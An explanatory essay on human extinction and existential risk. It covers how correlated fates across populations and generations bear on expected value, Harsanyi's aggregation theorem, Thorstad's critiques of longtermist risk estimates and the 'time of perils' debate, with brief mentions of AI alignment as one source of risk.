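# Extinction, AI alignment and the shared fate of future generations

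## What does it mean for future generations to share one fate?

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity. Unlike the wars, famines and epidemics of history, it would remove both the people alive at the time and every generation that would have come after them. Present-day writers worry mainly about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI, and less about asteroids and supervolcanoes. Any of these, if it ended humanity, would give later generations a *shared fate*, meaning outcomes so linked that what happens to one population or generation also happens to the others. A lasting failure of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend, or aims that are good) might also create a shared fate by shaping every later life, even if nobody died of it.

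Ethics and welfare economics, the branch of economics used to rank outcomes for whole societies, deal with whether such a link makes a disaster worse or gives anyone more reason to prevent it. Both rely on a few distinctions that people blur in ordinary speech.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, defines the disaster of extinction as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe. The definition is not limited to the human species because it would not necessarily be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species, or gave way to successors who were just as intelligent and sentient.

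Whether humanity has gone extinct can still be a matter of judgement. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of emulated minds, copied long ago from scans of people and running on computers. Many would hesitate to call this extinction, but someone who wants to conserve humanity roughly as it is might say that humanity had ended even before this point. The puzzle mostly disappears for the near future, because the end of the species would very likely also be the end of humanity in any wider sense.

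The term *existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the premature extinction of intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent review (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), repeats it. The philosopher Toby Ord shortens it to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves finds the word "potential" unclear. Suppose a global dictatorship takes power and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. A free future could still come about, so if potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, even though it seems to be a clear case of existential catastrophe.

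Greaves's remedy is to use *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, the expected value of the future on the day of the takeover falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0, which is 1. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where immediate and painless extinction counts as a total loss. Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold for a "large" fraction.

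The dictatorship example also shows the difference between two ways of judging an event. *Ex ante* evaluation is based on people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post* evaluation on how things may turn out afterwards. The takeover is an existential catastrophe ex ante on the day it happens, but ex post only if the regime endures. If the regime collapsed after ten years, the takeover would have been very bad but, ex post, not an existential catastrophe. Greaves leans towards the ex ante definition but doesn't claim a decisive argument for it. The choice between the two matters more when many people or populations face risks together.

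### Ten populations

Suppose ten populations live on ten remote islands, with no contact between them, and each has a 10% chance of destruction this century. That 10% is the *individual probability*, which statisticians call the marginal probability. It is the chance that one given person, population or generation is affected, whatever happens to the rest. It doesn't determine how the ten fates are correlated.

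The ten islands might face *independent risks*, such as an unrelated volcano on each, so that learning that one island has perished doesn't change the probability that any of the others will. Or a single event, such as an asteroid collision, could determine what happens to all of them, with a 10% chance that all ten are destroyed and a 90% chance that all ten survive. These cases differ in *correlation*, the degree to which two uncertain outcomes go together, measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

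| | Independent risks | One event decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given population perishes | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of populations lost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none perishes | about 35% | 90% |
| Chance that exactly one perishes | about 39% | 0 |
| Chance that all ten perish | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Correlation between any two fates | 0 | 1 |

If the risks are independent, the chance that every population escapes is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the chance that none escapes is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The expected loss is one population in both columns (ten times 10%), because expected values add up whether or not the outcomes are correlated. The volcanoes will probably destroy one or two islands, with about a 1.3% chance of destroying four or more, while the asteroid will probably destroy none but could destroy all ten.

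A danger can also be partly shared. Suppose a shared event has a 5% chance of striking, and each island also faces a local danger of about 5.3%. Each island still has a 10% chance of destruction and the expected loss is still one island, but the chance of losing all ten is now about 5%, and the correlation between any two islands is roughly 0.47. Most real dangers are presumably partly shared.

An islander who cares only about her own island has no reason to prefer either the volcanoes or the asteroid, because her island is equally likely to survive in both cases. But the outcomes differ for the ten islands as a group. By the end of the century, the volcanoes will usually have destroyed some islands and spared others, and it is almost certain that someone will be left to resettle the empty ones. With the asteroid, all the islands share the same fate, and there is a one in ten chance that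 everyone dies.

### Two meanings of "common cause"

The asteroid is what philosophers of science call a *common cause*, one event with many effects. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with his example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each has an 80% chance of falling ill; on other nights each has a 10% chance. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Two events A and B are positively correlated, as these illnesses are, when p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B).

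Here the correlation is about 0.31, compared with 1 for the asteroid, because tainted food does not always make people ill and people sometimes fall ill without it. The food accounts for the whole correlation, so once you know whether it was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't help you predict whether the other is.

People who write about existential risk also use the phrase in its campaigning sense, to mean a goal that many people have reason to support. Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, starts with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. This person has a reason to help prevent extinction, because if everyone dies there is no more art. The same argument works for friendship, knowledge, justice or nearly anything else. Leech lists many people to whom it does not apply, including egoists, those who think life is bad on balance, and those who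 believe that acting morally means honouring a value in their own conduct, not promoting it in the world.

The two senses of "common cause" are independent, in that neither implies the other. Everyone could favour protecting ten islands from ten unrelated volcanoes, which would make it a common cause in Leech's sense, though the islands share no fate. An asteroid that destroyed all ten islands would be the common cause of their destruction even if everyone welcomed it.

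### Why generations are not islands

Under Reichenbach's principle, two events can be correlated because they share a common cause or, more simply, because one causes the other. The second explanation applies to generations, since a later one cannot exist unless the earlier ones did.

Now suppose the ten populations are successive generations, each descended from the one before. Before each generation can be born, the line must survive a danger with a 10% chance of ending it, and the ten dangers are as independent as the volcanoes were. The first generation has a 10% chance of never living, and the tenth has a 65% chance because the line must survive all ten dangers to reach it. The expected loss rises from one generation to slightly more than four. If the fourth generation never lives, neither does any later one, but the first three may have lived full lives. Strictly, then, the generations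 that share a fate are those that would have lived after the extinction.

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell (1982), an American writer on nuclear war, imagined two disasters. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable Earth and may one day repopulate it. In the second, a substance sterilises everyone alive but does them no other harm, so nobody dies early but the world slowly empties. Schell called this loss of all future generations a "second death", separate from the deaths of the living, and wrote: "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth." In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) draw the distinction in terms of insurance, arguing that having children at least partly offsets the risk of one's own death, but nothing offsets the death of everyone.

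How many people extinction removes depends on what would have happened without it. The right comparison is a history in which the cause of extinction is absent, as far as possible, and everything else stays the same. Mogensen supports this with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman absent-mindedly steps in front of a bus and dies. It would be perverse to measure her loss against a life in which the same bus cripples her and she dies of her injuries a few weeks later, rather than a life in which there was no bus. Likewise, the loss from extinction isn't small just because anyone who survived the same catastrophe would soon have died out anyway. This method works well for an asteroid but less well for climate change, because some of the warming has already happened and is part of the history that has to stay fixed.

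### Linked existence and linked quality

Schell's sterilising substance determines whether later people live at all, which we can call *linked existence*. The lasting dictatorship leaves people to be born much as before but determines how well they live, which is *linked quality*. An existential catastrophe can involve either link or both, as Greaves's examples show. A permanent totalitarian regime, perhaps one that AI helps to keep in power, would affect almost only quality. Extreme climate change that permanently lowered the number of people the Earth can feed, without bringing extinction any nearer, would affect existence, because each generation would still be born but would be smaller than it would otherwise have been. A nuclear war or pandemic that left a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, would affect both.

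It matters whether the shared fate is a bad regime or extinction, because only people who exist can suffer. Greaves observes that those who doubt early extinction would be so bad are still likely to regard a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe of the highest order. An argument about shared fate may therefore persuade someone in one case but not the other.

A catastrophe of existential size need not involve a shared fate. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment. The sadist and the victims then die, and life is back to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value equals that from extinction, though the generations after 2200 are unaffected. The case is unrealistic, as Greaves acknowledges. In the cases that worry people in practice, the loss is spread across the whole future, but the size of the loss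 does not imply that spread.

### What is in dispute

One open question is how strongly the fates of future generations are linked. Extinction prevents all later generations from existing, but a generation that survives one danger still faces the next, so survival does not link their fates the way extinction does.

Some risks may tie the fates of people on different planets together more closely than others. In a passage quoted in the essay *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Ord expects that if people ever live on several planets, the risks of war, disease and tyranny would be somewhat correlated between them, and the risk from unaligned artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) almost completely correlated. The essay casts doubt on the claim about AI.

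The link may not matter morally. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, which Torres shares, only the suffering and early deaths in the process count, so Schell's painless emptying of the world need not be bad at all. On further-loss views, the absence of later generations is an additional evil, sometimes a vastly greater one. On pro-extinctionist views, that absence would be an improvement, though most people who hold these views still condemn killing anyone to bring it about. But even accepting a further-loss view does not by itself show that the link makes things worse. In the islands example, the correlation rose from 0 to 1 while the expected loss stayed at one population.

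## Does the link between generations change the expected value of preventing extinction?

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, counting everyone who ever lives. Someone who holds this view and ranks prospects by expected value must be indifferent between the volcanoes and the asteroid, at least if nothing but the ten island populations is at stake. This is because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values of its parts, even if the parts are correlated.

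### Why the correlation cancels out

Two islands are enough to show this. Let p be the chance that a given island perishes, and q the chance that both do. Each island then perishes alone with probability p − q, and the expected number of islands lost is

2 × q + 1 × 2(p − q) = 2p.

The expected number of islands lost doesn't depend on q. If p is 10% and the risks are independent, there is a 1% chance of losing both islands and an 18% chance of losing exactly one. If a single asteroid would destroy either both islands or neither, there is a 10% chance of losing both and no chance of losing just one. Losing both is then 9 percentage points more likely and losing just one is 18 points less likely, but these changes cancel because losing both counts twice.

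The same reasoning works for any number of people and any mixture of risks. On the total view, the value of a history is the sum of people's well-being, so its expected value is the sum of each person's expected well-being. Linking people's fates therefore doesn't change the expected value if each person's probabilities stay the same.

That condition matters because a link can also change the individual probabilities. The chain of ten generations had a larger expected loss than the islands because descent made the later generations less likely to live. Ten unconnected populations with the same chances of dying out would have the same expected loss, so the correlation between the generations does not itself add to the loss.

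Counting descendants also changes the comparison in the islands example. If any survivors can resettle the empty islands, the total view strongly favours the volcanoes, because every later islander has a lower chance of existing under the asteroid. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point in 1984 by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents the rest of human history. He believed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

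### How much the loss can vary

Correlation does affect how far the actual loss is likely to fall from the expected one. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. If N populations each have a probability p of perishing, and every pair of fates has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number lost is

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent risks, and the bracket scales it according to the correlation between each population's fate and those of the N − 1 others. For the ten islands, the variance is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 if the risks are independent and 9 if a single event destroys all or none. The partly shared danger, with a correlation of roughly 0.47, gives about 4.7. The variance would be zero if exactly one island, chosen at random, were always destroyed, because the number lost would never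 change even though each island would still have a 10% chance of destruction.

The gap widens as the numbers grow. Suppose ten billion people each have a 10% chance of dying, so the expected toll is a billion. If the risks are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 30,000, and the toll will be very close to a billion. If the risks are fully shared, the standard deviation is three billion, and either nobody dies or everyone does.

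This difference does not affect expected value. One of the best-known results in welfare economics supports leaving it out, although to many people the omission looks like a defect.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what is now called his *aggregation theorem*, which has three premises. The first is that each person's prospects can be ranked by expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. The second is that society's prospects can also be ranked by the expected value of some number W. The third is a *Pareto condition*, which says that if two prospects are equally good for every individual, they are equally good overall. Together, these premises imply that W is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The weights are positive under a stronger Pareto condition, which says that a prospect is better overall if it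 is better for someone and worse for nobody. Adding impartiality makes the weights equal.

The Pareto condition alone rules out any concern about correlation between people's fates. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben both live or both die. In a second prospect, the coin decides which one of them lives. Either way, each has a 50% chance of living. If each person's utility depends only on whether that person lives, the two prospects are equally good for each of them, so the Pareto condition implies that they are equally good overall. A planner therefore can't prefer the second prospect because it avoids the risk of losing everyone, or the first because it guarantees that Ann and Ben end up equal.

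The example also shows where the sum comes from. If the two prospects are equally good overall, then

½W(both live) + ½W(neither lives) = ½W(only Ann lives) + ½W(only Ben lives).

If W is zero when neither Ann nor Ben lives, then its value when both live must equal the sum of its values when only Ann lives and when only Ben lives. So their dying together adds no loss beyond the two separate losses.

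The argument's premises can be disputed. Real islanders might care about each other, so that surviving alone would be worse than surviving in company, and the prospects would then no longer be equally good for them. Someone who thinks a total loss is worse than the sum of its parts can reject the Pareto condition, or replace it with one of the weaker versions that welfare economists have proposed. Harsanyi's proof also concerns a fixed set of people, whereas extinction determines who will exist. The total view deals with this by assuming that a person who never lives contributes zero to the sum, but that assumption does not follow from the theorem.

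### Reach

If the correlation has no value of its own, the enormous value that many writers see in preventing extinction must come from *reach*, the number of people whose individual risk a single act changes. When an act lowers the risk by the same amount for everyone it reaches, the expected number of lives saved is the number of people multiplied by that reduction.

An act can have great reach even if the people it affects don't share a fate. Suppose ten million people each have a one in a thousand chance of dying of tetanus, which does not spread from person to person, so their risks are nearly independent. A vaccination campaign that halves the risk saves 5,000 lives in expectation. Now suppose ten million people live below a dam with a one in a thousand chance of bursting and drowning them all. Engineers who halve that chance also save 5,000 lives in expectation. The vaccine will save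 roughly 5,000 people, while the dam work will probably save nobody but might save ten million.

An intervention can also have little reach even when people share a fate. If an asteroid threatens all ten islands, but the islanders can afford a shelter on only one, the shelter protects a tenth of the islanders.

Extinction usually links the fates of later generations, because an event that would prevent one of them from living would prevent them all. Anyone who averts it therefore changes the prospects of every later person. This is the core of what Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, present as the standard argument. On that argument, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk has enormous expected value because the risk threatens the whole future.

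The best-known calculation is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, which allows for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) is then worth at least 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when the person lives or whether they already exist.

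He also gives a far larger estimate, 10^52 lives, for a future in which most minds run on computers. He writes that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His numbers actually multiply to 10^30. The error hardly affects his argument, but it shows that intuition is little help with numbers this large.

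Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue similarly in *The case for strong longtermism*. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and the strong version is that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions. They first assume expected value and the total view, but later argue that the case still holds under several changes to these assumptions. Their scenarios range from 10^14 future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

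Since these numbers differ so widely, the largest scenario that someone takes at all seriously dominates the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the galaxy adds 10^32 expected lives, while a 50% chance of no future people only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved, compared with around $4,000 for malaria nets.

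Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are far too high. Bostrom's calculation requires reducing the cumulative risk, which is the chance of extinction at any point in the billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, yet many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. People alive today can mostly lower the risk only in their own century and those close to it. If every later century carries a 20% risk, a one-off reduction of 10^−8 in this century's risk is worth about fifty lives by Thorstad's formula. The estimates of fifty lives and a hundred million differ over how many people one act can reach and how much it can improve their prospects. Neither calculation gives any weight to the correlation between those people's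 fates.

### When survival and quality go together

Correlation doesn't change the expected value of a sum. It does matter when the value of the future depends on two conditions both holding, because the calculation then involves a product.

Suppose humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving this century and a 0.5 chance of developing the institutions that would make a long future good. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the wisdom that produces good institutions also prevents extinction, so that good institutions appear only in histories where humanity survives, the chance of both is 0.5. If the path to good institutions is dangerous, and every history that ends in extinction would otherwise have gone well, the chance of both is 0.3. If a good, long future is worth 100 and anything else 0, the expected value of the future ranges from 30 to 50 across these cases,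 though the two original probabilities are the same in each.

The expected value of a product is the product of the expected values plus the *covariance*, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Here the covariance is between −0.1 and 0.1. Including it doesn't conflict with Harsanyi's theorem, because the correlation is between two features of the same future, survival and quality, and it changes every future person's own prospects.

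A future worth either 100 or nothing is a simplification that can matter a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would be justified if the likely futures were divided this sharply, but that people can also improve the long-term future in ways that do not reduce that risk.

Advanced AI may be a case where risk and value rise together. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry, attributes to Ord the point that some risks are more likely in worlds with high potential. Its example is AI, which could bring humanity closer to what it might achieve but carries a risk of failed alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that a future with advanced AI has a 20% risk of catastrophe and is otherwise worth 100, while a future without it has a 10% risk and is otherwise worth 10. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the future with AI has twice the risk but an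 expected value of 80, compared with 9 for the future without it. The order could reverse if the assumed benefits of AI were smaller, so comparing the risks alone doesn't show which future is better.

Estimates of the expected loss from extinction can be too high if they ignore the fact that riskier futures contain fewer people. Thorstad points to a calculation of the value of biosecurity in which the researchers separately estimated the number of catastrophes per century and the number of future life-years, then multiplied them, even though the two are strongly inversely correlated. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century, or a safe one, with a 0.1% risk. Extinction this century would lose an expected 5 centuries in the dangerous world and 1,000 in the safe one. Multiplying the average risk, about 10%, by the average loss,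 about 500 centuries, gives an expected loss of around 50 centuries. But the expected loss is one century in both the dangerous world (0.2 × 5) and the safe one (0.001 × 1,000), so multiplying the averages overstates it about fiftyfold.

### Dangers that overlap

Correlation between the dangers themselves also matters, because humanity can go extinct only once. If two dangers each have a 10% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 20% minus the chance that both would cause it.

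| How the two dangers are related | Total risk | Risk after removing one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| Always coincide | 10% | 10% | none |
| Never coincide | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The expected number of dangers that strike is 0.2 in every row, because expected values are additive. But future people lose no more from two fatal dangers than from one, so their expected loss depends on the chance that at least one strikes. That chance is part of every later person's individual probability, and it can be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

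Ord discusses these combinations in his book *The Precipice* (2020). According to the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. Since nobody can measure these correlations well, he recommends working out the priorities as if the risks were independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and seeing how much the answer changes. With two 10% risks, the independent and anti-correlated cases give almost the same result. Only strong positive correlation changes the result much, and removing a single risk can then be nearly useless.

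*A critique of The Precipice* explains that Ord usually measures a risk's importance by how much it contributes to the total risk. When dangers overlap, these contributions need not add up to the total. If two 10% dangers always coincide, removing only one leaves the total unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 10 percentage points. It may then be better to target whatever makes them coincide. Ord gives war between great powers as one example of something that raises other risks. He puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if people knew the great powers would not fight each other. That reduction is more than one percentage point, which is more than most of the specific dangers he examines contribute.

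In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller considers a negative correlation between unfriendly artificial general intelligence and the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all civilisations from spreading through space. In his models humanity is at risk from at most one of them, so evidence for one counts against the other. Oddly, convincing evidence for both should possibly leave us more hopeful than convincing evidence for only one. This is compatible with the table, where dangers that never coincide produce the highest total risk. The table holds each danger's probability fixed, while Miller asks how those probabilities should change with new evidence.

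Even when dangers are independent, the value of reducing one depends on the others, because the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two dangers, one with a 4% chance of survival and the other with a 40% chance. Raising the first chance to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8). In the paper's first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers, trying to minimise the chance that any would strike. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive.

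The effect is small when all the dangers are small. With two independent 10% risks of extinction, removing one raises the chance of survival by 9 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by 10. With two independent 90% risks, removing one still adds 9 points, because the other will probably end humanity anyway, but then removing the other adds 90.

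## Does surviving one danger secure all later generations?

Surviving a danger secures later generations only against that danger. How much it improves their prospects depends on the *hazard rate* (the chance of extinction in one period given survival until then) and how that rate changes over time. Surviving one great danger makes later generations nearly safe from extinction if almost no danger follows, but it only delays a likely extinction if equally great dangers keep arising.

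### How far one generation's fate predicts another's

Let S(t) be the chance that generation t ever lives. If the line must survive a 1% hazard before each generation can be born, S(t) = 0.99^t. Now take generation s and some later generation t. Generation t can't live unless generation s did, so the chance that both live is just S(t). If their fates were independent, it would be S(s)S(t). The covariance is the gap between the two:

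S(t) − S(s)S(t) = S(t)(1 − S(s)).

Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. For an event with probability p, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], so the correlation between the existence of generation s and that of generation t is

√[S(t)(1 − S(s)) / (S(s)(1 − S(t)))].

| Hazard per generation | Correlation, generations 1 and 2 | Correlation, generations 1 and 100 | Chance that generation 100 lives |
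|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 0.71 | 0.08 | 37% |
| 10% every time | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.003% |
| 10% once, then 0.01% | almost 1 | 0.95 | 89% |
| 10% once, then none | 1 | 1 | 90% |

If each generation faces a constant 1% risk of extinction, the fates of the first and hundredth generations are only weakly linked. Learning that generation 1 lived raises the chance that generation 100 will live only from 36.6% to 37.0%. Learning that generation 1 never lived would lower that chance to zero, but this happens only one time in a hundred. By contrast, generations 99 and 100 have a correlation of 0.99, because nearly all the dangers that could prevent one from living would also prevent the other.

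If the only danger comes early, the fates of all later generations have a correlation of 1, however small the danger is. A one in a million risk would give the same correlation as a 10% risk, though removing the smaller risk would help those generations far less. So the correlation doesn't measure how much anyone can gain by reducing a risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rates add up to a finite total over all future time. They set natural dangers aside. It isn't enough for the hazard to keep falling. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving the first n of them is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance never drops below a half. The correlation between generation 1 and a later generation shrinks towards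 zero in the first case as the later generation gets more remote, but always stays above 0.57 in the second.

### The value of making one century safer

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets out a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

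Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk r has cancelled out, so halving a 20% risk gains the same half century as halving a 2% risk. A higher risk makes the cut larger but shortens the future that it protects. Half a century of life for all humanity is a great deal of good, but it is the most that halving this century's risk can achieve. Thorstad considers a cut of one trillionth, which gains a trillionth of a century's value, and suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

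Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points gains less time when the risk is high. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk.

Thorstad tries several ways of raising these values. One is to suppose that each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, or even a hundred times. Under the slower growth, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5 present centuries if the risk is 20%, and 50 if it is 0.2%. Under the faster growth, the same cut is worth 4.5 and 49,950, so growth helps most when the risk is already low. Another is to suppose that an act today could lower the risk in every future century. With a 20% risk, a 10% cut in all of them is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth forty-five. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential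 Risk Mitigation* extends these models to more complicated patterns of risk and to effects that last for varying lengths of time.

These results depend on the distinction between risk per century and cumulative risk. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A 20% risk per century gives a cumulative risk of 89% over ten centuries.

The same distinction affects cost estimates. Thorstad reworks the biosecurity calculation mentioned earlier, in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any one time for a million years. On their highest estimate of the biological risk, 2% per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the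 cost rises to $50, because other dangers would soon end most of the future the programme protects. If the programme lowers the biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. The journal version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024), concludes that such corrections may threaten the case for reducing existential risk.

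### A time of perils

The simple model treats later centuries as no safer than this one. Many people who think the present risk is high believe instead that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technology has given people the means to destroy themselves, and if they learn to control it, the risk will fall and stay low.

Reducing extinction risk this century gains far more if the risk is much lower afterwards. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity reaches the safer period, it can expect to survive for about 10,000 more centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of getting there by five percentage points, which adds about 500 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, halving it for this century alone would add half a century.

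If the perils last for N centuries, and V is the value of a future that starts out safe, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

The first term is what the cut adds during the perils, and it can never exceed f × v. The second is the improved chance of reaching safety. Applied to a halving of the present 10% risk, the formula gives these gains, in centuries:

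| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 centuries | 2.2 | 20 | 194 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Forever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So the gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a whole year. The first has good reason to put great effort into surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die before the year is out, and might do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

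If this century is a time of perils, humanity will probably survive later dangers once it has survived this one. This ties the fate of later generations closely to that of the present generation, and it makes reducing today's risk valuable.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Someone who blames technology for today's danger has to explain why the more powerful technology of the future won't be even more dangerous. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser. Ord develops this hope by comparing humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity.

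Thorstad doubts that these could reduce the risk enough. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a single world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either government has now. Even for a country with 5% of the world's people, the increase would be only twentyfold, while a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is two-thousandfold. But this arithmetic measures the motive to reduce risk, and the risk itself need not fall in proportion. If countries stopped preparing for war with each other, for example, they might remove a large danger all at once. It is harder to answer Thorstad's broader complaint that neither Sagan nor Ord explains in much detail how wisdom would grow or how quickly it would make people safer.

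Thorstad argues that space settlement would offer less protection than it may seem to, because it would mainly guard against natural dangers, and Ord puts the risk from those at only one in ten thousand over the next century.

Economists have a more developed argument based on wealth. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, while they have more to lose if humanity dies out. They should therefore give up more consumption for safety. For similar reasons, some economists expect pollution to rise and then fall as incomes grow, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a version of this curve for existential risk.

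Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas engineered pandemics and rogue AI would come from technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best amount on safety, but in practice each country would prefer the others to pay.

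Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model, and they believe the new one withstands Thorstad's criticism. In the new model, technology raises the hazard directly, and a planner can lower it by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough, the planner accepts a rising hazard at first but later spends so much on safety that the hazard falls exponentially, giving humanity a positive chance of lasting survival. In the borderline case, where well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, so extinction is eventually certain.

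In one of their simulations, the hazard is about 0.1% per year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. The simulation discounts the future at 2% per year, so the planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations. But the result relies on a planner who sets safety policy for the whole world, and Thorstad's point about countries leaving the burden to others applies here too.

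In their model, stopping technological growth at a level that carried any hazard would also make extinction certain eventually, because the hazard would never fall. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Advanced AI is the most important gap in Thorstad's case. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that a single AI system, or a government equipped with one, might become powerful enough to suppress every other existential risk. *High risk, low reward* leaves this argument aside as too large for one paper. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) likewise limits its negative conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. Many of Thorstad's opponents think AI is both the largest present danger and the most likely way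 out of danger, so his doubts about wisdom, wealth and space may not persuade them.

### Uncertainty about the hazard

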